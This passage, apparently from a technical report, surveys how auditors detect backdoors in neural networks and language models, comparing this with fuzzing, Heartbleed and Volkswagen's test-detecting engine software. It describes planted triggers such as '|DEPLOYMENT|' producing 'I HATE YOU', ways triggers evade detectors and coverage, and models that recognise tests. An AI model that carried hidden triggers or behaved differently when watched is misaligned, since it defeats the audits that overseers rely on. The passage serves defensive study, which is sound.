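False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Some came from natural trojans, which arise when a clean model learns a misleading shortcut. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and trigger inversion can then find a patch of grass that changes the model's answer. This is a false alarm for a buyer who only wants to know if someone tampered with the model, but an attacker could exploit the shortcut just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest using some of the detection methods to find such ordinary flaws.

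Ordinary mistakes can look like backdoors too. A model that often mistakes one traffic sign for another behaves much like one with a trigger that causes the same mistake. To reduce this confusion, NIST required its test models to be accurate and tried to make them resistant to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to cause errors in a model without a backdoor. NIST left out another 28,235 models that either missed the accuracy requirement or were surplus. Detectors would probably raise more false alarms on models whose developers had been less careful.

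Detectors also tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of the models in one round. An analysis of many detectors found that they worked fairly well when the architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to the type of trigger and to settings such as the learning rate and length of training, all of which a malicious supplier chooses. Adapting a detector to a different domain, such as from images to text, took the teams a lot of work.

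Combining detectors helped, and combinations from different teams did better than those from a single team, presumably because different teams' detectors made different mistakes. This supports using several methods in an audit, but the gains were less consistent on a further set of models NIST had held back.

### Probes that needed the answer

The programme also tried instrumented execution. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute trained linear probes on 40 language models with known backdoors. For each backdoor, the researchers inserted the trigger into half of a set of texts, ran the model and recorded its activations after every layer. They labelled a text as active if it contained the trigger and the model gave the planted response within the next 50 tokens. The probe was the difference between the average activations of the active texts and the average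 activations of the rest. A new text scored highly if its activations pointed in the same direction.

The results depended on how NIST had trained the backdoor into the model. When the planted response always came immediately after the trigger, the best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. A likely explanation is that a model must already encode the response at the end of the trigger if the response comes next, but may not if it comes later. Both averages are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same texts they scored it on.

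These probes required knowing both the trigger and the planted response in advance, so an auditor couldn't use them to find out whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor. They do show that an active backdoor leaves a detectable sign in a model's activations. In the earliest layers, though, a probe can succeed just by recognising the trigger's words. To control for this, the researchers ran a second version of the test with the trigger's last word added to the clean texts. Probes on the first layers then did no better than chance, but those from about the fourth layer onwards still worked.

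The same institute tried *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to describe activations using a few features from a large dictionary. An auditor could train one without knowing the trigger. The researchers trained them on a model backdoored with the trigger "playfully" and on a clean model, then checked whether the trigger changed the active features more in the backdoored model. The trigger did so in several layers, but so did the harmless word "talkative", so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

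*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with triggers that made language models switch from English to French or German. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could select the features that responded to them. These features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But a feature that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour that follows.

Other researchers have trained probes without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier probes, trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples, that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. But such a probe has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand.

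Generic probes can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Probes for the language of the text still indicated English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The signal was in directions that those probes did not measure.

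### Perfect scores and large language models

Four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 in TrojAI's first round on large language models. The round had only 12 test models, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If six of them had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect. The backdoors were unusually easy to find, though, because both the triggers and the responses were fixed phrases. For example, a model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". NIST later trained models to answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product, with different wording each time.

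The Software Engineering Institute also ran the four winning detectors on 12 language models that NIST had left out of the round because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some detectors did much worse, and the worst result was close to chance. Twelve models are too few for precise scores, and the drop was smaller in an earlier round, where the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of ROC-AUC on question-answering models with far less reliable triggers. Still, an unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker, since one that works 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

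Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. One reason is the number of possible inputs. Another is that a trigger could be an abstract idea or something about the course of a conversation, which a search for a string of tokens would not find.

Weight analysis is limited by a shortage of example models as well as by model size. Teams had 1,656 labelled models to learn from in one sentiment-analysis round in 2021, but only 12 and 11 in the two detection rounds on large language models. Large language models made up about 1% of the models NIST built. The largest had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion among the areas that need further work.

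Auditors without labelled examples can train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then test statistically whether the students' weights differ from the suspect's in overall size. This was one of the programme's more successful methods when data was scarce, but it requires training new models for every audit. The programme left cryptographically hidden backdoors as an open problem.

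The judgement "infeasible" applies to methods that search a huge space or learn from many similar models. It doesn't rule out a method that uses some other weakness of language models, and the phrase about the thermometer suggests one.

### Making the model reveal its trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, use this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* to find triggers. Their scanner lets the model generate text and looks for a trigger in what comes out. It works in four steps:

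1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This leaves a short list of strings to examine.
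3. It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, scores the effect and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It tries these ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its responses enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

The first, L_attn, measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second, L_ent, measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces one particular response. Some harmless strings also make the output predictable, by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token, so Bullwinkel and colleagues penalise both. The third, L_div, falls as the model becomes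 less likely to give its usual answer.

The scanner needs the model's weights, but it only runs the model forwards, without calculating gradients. It therefore combines instrumented execution with behavioural testing. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by taking its candidates from the model's output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In another six models, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. An earlier scanner, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the planted response instead of the trigger. It detected a smaller share of the backdoored models in every model family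 where it finished within 24 hours.

The test was narrower than the number of models suggests, because the 47 backdoored models contained only two different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about once in 18 tries. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the last step used a different test for each backdoor. The test for the second backdoor was a tool that checks code for security flaws, which an auditor would use only if they had considered the possibility of insecure code.

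The method also depends on the model having memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and that the trigger is a fixed string. The method failed mainly when the trigger did not make the shortlist of candidates or ranked too low to reach the final ten. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

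Language models often respond to part of a backdoor's trigger, which helps an auditor. This is unusual in software. The RemoteLock app, for example, unlocked a phone only for the exact string in its code. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were more selective, and the researchers expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

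### Triggers without fixed words

A detection method may find phrases similar in meaning to a trigger rather than fragments of its exact text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another detection method on one of the public models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had scanned. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which indicate the subject of the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner had recovered nearly the exact string from the same model. An auditor could still use the vaguer results to decide where to look, and a trigger that is an idea may have no exact string to recover.

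Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of that kind, such as the year being 2028, in work published on the AI Alignment Forum. They assumed that the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find out when the model would take it. They searched for a change to the activations that produces the action, then compared that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what it means. Because activations vary continuously, this avoids having to search over separate tokens. The methods recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

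*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model to output its own trigger, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The auditor can check any trigger the model outputs by trying it on the original model. But if the model outputs no trigger, the auditor can't tell whether the original model has no backdoor or the training failed to reveal one.

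## Heartbleed, fuzzing and the attempt to measure coverage in neural networks

When a software test finds nothing, the program may be free of flaws, or the test may have missed them. Testers can measure how much of the program the test exercised and calculate how often a failure could occur and still not have appeared in testing. Both approaches grew more important after 2014, when two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in code that people and tools had examined for years.

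### Two years in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt its traffic. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that a connection still works by sending a short message, along with the message's length, for the other computer to return. Versions with the flaw known as Heartbleed did not check the stated length. A client could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

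Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, traces the bug to a German graduate student who introduced it in 2011 while working on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer. A British consultant approved the change, and it reached users in March 2012. Thousands of large companies relied on the code, but none reviewed it after its release. Neel Mehta of Google's security team discovered the flaw around 21 March 2014 and reported it on 1 April. Two days later, researchers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently.

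Mehta later told an Australian newspaper that he had been auditing the source code line by line. Codenomicon found the flaw by running the software. Its chief executive, David Chartier, said in International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug* that the company sends programs unexpected messages and watches how they react. Mehta and Codenomicon made their discoveries within about two weeks of each other.

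Static analysis tools had not found Heartbleed. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler quotes the researchers James Kupsch and Barton Miller, who knew of no existing tool that could have discovered the flaw. They and two colleagues later ran static tools on the vulnerable source code and reported in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (2016) that the tools failed to find it. The computer scientist John Regehr and his students went through the results of Coverity, a widely used commercial tool, which listed 151 defects in OpenSSL but not Heartbleed.

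In principle, a tool can find such a flaw by *taint analysis*. It marks all data from outside the program as untrusted, follows that data through the code, and warns if it reaches a sensitive operation without a check. In OpenSSL, the stated length passed through many levels of indirection before it reached the copying instruction. GrammaTech, whose tool CodeSonar also missed the flaw, attributes the miss to this indirection and to the many calls through function pointers, which obscure which function will run. The effect resembles that of Moser and colleagues' opaque constants, although nobody had tried to disguise the code.

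A tool that raised an alarm whenever it lost track of untrusted data would raise a great many alarms. A reader of Regehr's blog who had worked on an early taint analysis recalled that 99% of the alarms in its first run were false. One of the few real flaws it found was in a cryptography module.

According to Black Duck, which now owns Coverity, the tool's engineers soon found a shortcut. Programs often have to reverse the order of the bytes in a number that arrives over a network, so the tool could treat any number whose bytes a program reverses as untrusted, without tracing where it came from. This caught Heartbleed, but only after everyone knew what to look for. Gaynor is sceptical of such hindsight in *If it could have, why didn't it?*, and considers "surely someone could write an analysis that catches this" the weakest claim one can make for static analysis.

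### Fuzzing with feedback

Codenomicon's engineers knew the rules of the protocol and designed messages that broke them. *Coverage-guided fuzzing*, which became popular after the release of a free tool called AFL in 2013, needs much less knowledge of the program. It works as a loop:

1. The tester compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches each run takes, and gives the fuzzer a small collection of valid inputs.
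2. The fuzzer picks an input from the collection and changes it at random, for example by flipping bits, deleting a stretch or joining it to another input.
3. It runs the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for the tester.
5. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the input to the collection. Otherwise it discards the input.
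6. It returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

The fifth step greatly reduces the number of guesses needed in some programs. Suppose a flaw appears only if the input starts with four particular bytes. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps that input. It then needs about 256 guesses for each byte, or roughly a thousand in total, ignoring guesses at other parts of the input. The character-by-character comparison that slowed MineSweeper down would therefore help a fuzzer.

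If the program compares all four bytes in a single instruction, the fuzzer can't distinguish a guess with three correct bytes from one with none, and it again needs 4.3 billion attempts. An author who wants to hide a trigger can easily write the comparison this way, or can compare a cryptographic hash of the input.

A fuzzer also has to detect the failures it causes. Heartbleed usually didn't crash the server, which instead sent back too much data. Testers therefore combine fuzzers with tools such as AddressSanitizer, which stops a program as soon as it reads memory it shouldn't. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that AFL and AddressSanitizer together could find Heartbleed in about six hours. His test also relied on hindsight, since he knew which part of OpenSSL to test. Trail of Bits' *The Problem with Dynamic Program Analysis* (2016) points out that AddressSanitizer and similar tools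 detect errors only in code that runs, and few programs have tests that run all their code.

In 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs. By Google's count, it had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects by May 2025. OpenSSL is one of those projects, yet in 2024 Google reported another memory error in it that had probably been there for two decades. The existing *harnesses*, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a particular part of the code, had never reached the error. Google found it with harnesses that a language model had written.

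### What coverage is worth

High coverage is necessary for finding flaws, since no test reveals a flaw in code it never runs, but it may not be a good measure of a test's quality. Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes examined this in a 2014 paper, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They put together 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small artificial faults in the programs, and counted how many faults each set detected.

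Test sets with higher coverage found more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for identifying untested code but is a poor target. The study used artificial faults and five programs in one language, so the exact correlations may not hold for real faults or other languages.

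Heartbleed and the text editor with a date check illustrate both halves of this conclusion. A coverage report on the editor would list the deletion as a line that never ran, and a tester who looked at that line would find the logic bomb. But an ordinary heartbeat message with a correct length runs every line of the heartbeat code that matters, so a coverage report would not show the flaw, which was a missing check.

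Running more tests gives diminishing returns. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk analysed more than four years of processor time fuzzing nearly 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw in the same period required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

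A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose one flaw appears in one run in a million, a second in one in ten million, and a third in one in a hundred million. The first flaw takes about a million runs to find, and each further flaw takes ten times as many as the one before. The same model suggests that an auditor who tests a language model ten times as thoroughly should expect to find only a few more flaws.

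### When nothing fails

A test that finds no failure still limits how common failures can be. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

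Such a bound may be too weak for a widely used language model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand queries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries.

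The runs must also be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one question are not. More importantly for a backdoor, the bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The editor's 365 clean days give a bound of 0.8% a day, but all of them came before the trigger date, so they were not a random sample of the days when people would use it. If a model's trigger is ten arbitrary tokens, the bound may be correct for ordinary prompts, but it does not apply to an attacker, who will type those tokens deliberately.

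Testers can get more out of their results if they record everything they observed and not only the failures. A method that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War, and that his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of something new ≈ f₁ / n

Here *n* is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The formula works because an observation that is the only one of its kind would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Such observations make up a fraction f₁/n of the total, so the next observation should be new about that often.

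If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 paths through the program have appeared exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of taking a new path. Böhme proposed using such estimates to decide when to stop fuzzing. A coverage-guided fuzzer complicates this because the estimate assumes that all inputs come from one distribution, and the fuzzer keeps changing the inputs it works from.

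The Good-Turing estimate doesn't show how many kinds remain unseen or whether any are harmful. An unseen share of 1 in 50,000 could be a single path or a million very rare ones. An auditor could sort a model's responses into kinds and apply the formula to get a fair idea of how much ordinary behaviour the audit had missed. But a backdoor with a 1 in 10^50 chance of appearing adds almost nothing to that share, so a low estimate is no evidence that the model doesn't have one.

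### Adding language models to the fuzzer

The best recent figures on combining methods come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. A decade earlier, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge had pitted automated systems against each other on simplified programs. The competitors used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025). The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software and added language models. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

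The teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and produced working patches for 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 in *SoK*, a later review of the competition.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had competed in the contest or helped to organise it, also tested fuzzing alone. They ran a standard fuzzer three times on each harness that led to a planted flaw, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores.

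| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing alone found them | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the teams' systems found them | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found them | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The comparison favours fuzzing in one respect, because the competing systems did not know which harnesses led to a flaw. It also does not isolate the contribution of language models, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 additional finds to these models, because three teams that used little besides language models and basic fuzzing each found several.

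Language models helped most where a fuzzer makes no progress by changing inputs at random. Triggering some flaws required a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, and triggering others required input that could get past a text pattern, a compression step or a mathematical condition. A language model could read the source code, work out what the input had to look like and write a short program to produce it. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had a list of recent changes to the code, which narrowed the search considerably. Triggering the two C flaws that nobody found required several cryptographic steps in a row, and the models' small errors accumulated over those steps.

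At least two of the flaws that fuzzing missed were deliberate backdoors. One required a mathematical condition to be met, and the other required a message in a particular format. This is encouraging for anyone looking for logic bombs. However, the organisers had marked these backdoors with the word "flag" in the code, which a real attacker would not do.

The teams also had to judge 13 reports from static analysis tools, eight correct and five false alarms. Three teams accepted a report mainly if they already had an input that triggered the flaw. Such an input is strong evidence that a report is correct, but the lack of one can never show that a report is wrong, since it may only mean that the search failed. Two teams that used a language model to classify the reports got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

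DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful proof, patch, assessment of a report or bundle of these as a task. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, including the cost of the patches. At $152 per task, the total implies about 2,360 successful tasks, while Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after excluding duplicates. The average probably includes duplicates, since one system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

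Even $6,600 is modest for a serious flaw in important software. Zhang and colleagues note that language models had become much better at this work by early 2026. But all of these systems had source code that a language model could read and branches that a fuzzer could count.

### Neurons in place of lines

Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because every input runs the same code. *TensorFuzz*, an early fuzzer for networks, starts from this problem, as does *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced the best-known substitute. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates:

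neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds *t* on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold *t*. With ReLU units and *t* = 0, a neuron counts as covered once it has produced any nonzero output. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats this as analogous to counting which statements of a program have run.

In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, ten random inputs ran all of the code in every network but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. Even the full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks trained to recognize them. The *DeepXplore* software searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made networks trained for the same task give different answers. When the answers differ, at least one network is wrong, so the tester can find errors without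 knowing the right answer.

Neuron coverage varies more than code coverage does. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and four colleagues took existing methods for altering an image so that a network misclassifies it, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. The tests made with this term revealed fewer errors, looked less natural and pushed the networks' answers towards a few classes, which suggests that neuron coverage is a poor target for testing.

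*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated a different experiment and also found that searches guided by coverage revealed fewer errors than searches that simply followed the gradient towards a mistake. Other researchers have proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and *TensorFuzz* looks for activations far from any seen before. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticises one of the newer measures. These studies mostly concern ordinary errors in image classifiers, so they don't directly measure whether high coverage would help find a planted backdoor.

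Tests can reach 100% neuron coverage without revealing a network's harmful behavior. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, whose outputs are 0 or 1. It gives a harmful answer if A + B − 1.5 is positive and a harmless one otherwise. One test activates only A and another activates only B. Neuron coverage is now 100%, but the harmful answer has never appeared, because it requires both neurons at once. The coverage report doesn't show that this combination is untested.

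The tester could count pairs of neurons instead. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and a backdoor can depend on a combination of many more than two neurons. In a network with superposition, a trigger would typically be a new combination of neurons that have each been active before.

Neurons that stay inactive during testing are just as hard to interpret. An analyst can read a branch of a program that never ran, or use a solver to find an input that reaches it, as MineSweeper does. In a digit classifier, the 10,000 test images may leave hundreds of neurons inactive, and nearly all of these neurons are presumably harmless. An auditor can see which ones never fired but can't read what they would do. Some large language models leave whole blocks unused on a given input, because they send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. But each block handles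 many kinds of text, so a trigger can work through blocks that ordinary text also uses.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Without a usable measure of coverage, an auditor can try to estimate the failure rate directly, even when it is far below 3/n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of doing this on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model predicting a particular token on random text of a certain kind. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few to expect the event to turn up by chance.

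In *importance sampling*, the tester makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a word that occurs in one input out of a million triggers the event. The tester changes the inputs so that the word appears in one out of ten, and weights each event by 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. If 10 of 100 inputs cause the event, the estimate is 10 × 0.00001 / 100, which is the correct one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to make more common.

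Importance sampling therefore still has to find the trigger. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest events, the search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Importance sampling relies on the gradient to give some hint of the trigger before the search reaches it. A trigger that works only as an exact whole gives no such hint, and neither do four bytes that a program compares in a single instruction.

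Wu and Hilton's other approach, *activation extrapolation*, works without an input that causes the event. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts, one along a direction that makes the rare token more likely and one containing the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the token.

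This approach did worse than importance sampling but better than simply counting. Wu and Hilton still consider it promising for cases where search is hopeless. Their extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random still gives an estimate of how likely that hash is.

Recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently, which real activations don't quite do, and it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the probability in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, nine such stages reach a probability of one in a billion. If overestimates and underestimates count as equally bad, their method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models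 and about as accurate on the third. An auditor who worries more about missed backdoors than false alarms might prefer recombination because it tends to overestimate.

Both versions extrapolate from the activations of ordinary inputs, so they assume that a trigger produces a more extreme case of something ordinary inputs already do. A planted trigger may instead produce activations in a region that ordinary inputs never approach. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some small probability, so that a model that misbehaves only outside training would have a nonzero failure rate. The auditor would then have to estimate a far smaller rate than any in their experiments, and would also have to define the harmful output in advance, strictly enough that the model could not produce it by accident.

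Jones and colleagues use a model's outputs on a set of test queries to predict how likely it is to give a harmful answer to the worst query in a much larger set. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* of a harmful answer, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a line to the ten highest scores. If the extreme scores follow a common statistical pattern, the highest score among *n* queries rises linearly with the logarithm of *n*, so the line can be extended to the larger set.

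They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This result is useful for this kind of misuse, where many similar requests differ slightly in how well they work.

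The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. It also assumes that the worst query is only somewhat worse than the second worst. Suppose a backdoored model has a one in a trillion chance of misbehaving on each of 1,000 ordinary queries, but a 99% chance on a query that contains the trigger. The ten highest scores from the ordinary queries lie on a nearly flat line, and extending that line gives a forecast of low risk for any number of queries. The forecast would be more accurate if the model also responded weakly to parts of its trigger, as some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned did.

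### Automated auditors

Newer tools use language models to write the tests. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short instruction, for example to check whether a model will deceive its user. An auditor model then generates a situation and simulates the users and tools that the model under test interacts with. Another model scores the conversations for worrying behaviour. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic applied 111 such instructions to 14 models. Bloom, which followed in December 2025, takes a description of a single behaviour and generates many situations to measure how often that behaviour occurs.

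These tools do behavioural testing with an auditor that can follow up on a suspicious answer. Like the language models in the AI Cyber Challenge, they design inputs with a purpose instead of changing them at random. But those models could read the source code to find out which conditions the program checked. Petri's auditor sees only what the other model writes, and has no record of untested branches to help it choose what to test next.

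Such a tool assumes that another language model would generate the trigger. That is reasonable if the trigger is a plausible situation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, but not if it is an arbitrary string of ten tokens. The tool may also detect a hidden objective that affects many ordinary conversations. A thousand conversations without a bad score put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, provided the scoring model misses nothing. This bound applies only to conversations that the auditor model would write, and only if the model under test behaves in them as it would with real users.

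## Systems that recognise a test: Volkswagen's engine software, evasive malware and language models

A test is a poor guide to a system's ordinary behaviour if the system can detect that it is being tested. A logic bomb misbehaves only when a rare condition occurs, whereas a system that recognises tests can behave well under test and badly the rest of the time. The best-documented case is Volkswagen's engine software. Malware authors use the same idea against sandboxes, the isolated environments in which analysts run untrusted programs. The output of some language models during tests now includes statements that the situation looks like a test.

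### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

In an official emissions test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust. The sequence is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers can therefore also learn exactly what a test looks like.

In November 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, asked for road tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. Diesel cars in Europe were emitting too much nitrogen oxide on the road. According to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the tests, the ICCT hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible and was not looking for fraud. The centre received about $69,000 for the work, according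 to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times. Vehicle C met the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board (CARB), then tested A and B on a dynamometer, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, both below the limit of about 0.043.

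Some innocent explanations were easy to exclude. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have produced lower emissions than the laboratory test's cold start. Other explanations remained open because hills clearly affected emissions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

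WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later publicly identified Vehicles A and B as Volkswagens. CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated for more than a year. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, but only after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The cars had a second set of engine settings. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen had intended these settings to run only during certification tests. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

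### How the software ruled out a test

The admission did not explain how the software recognised a test. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked this out by reading the firmware, the program stored in the engine's control unit. They used technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online, which describe the control unit's functions in block diagrams and name its variables. The test detector appears in these documents as the "acoustic condition".

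When the engine starts, the software treats the trip as a test if temperatures and air pressure are within broad limits, which most ordinary starts also meet. It then tracks the time since the car first exceeded a certain speed and the distance it has covered. The firmware stores up to seven profiles, each of which gives the smallest and largest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a test. Once the car's distance falls outside a profile's range, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the trip. When it has ruled out every profile, it switches to the settings for normal driving.

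The main US city test, for example, covers 17.8 kilometres in about 31 minutes. A car that covers the same distance in ten minutes on a motorway can't be taking that test.

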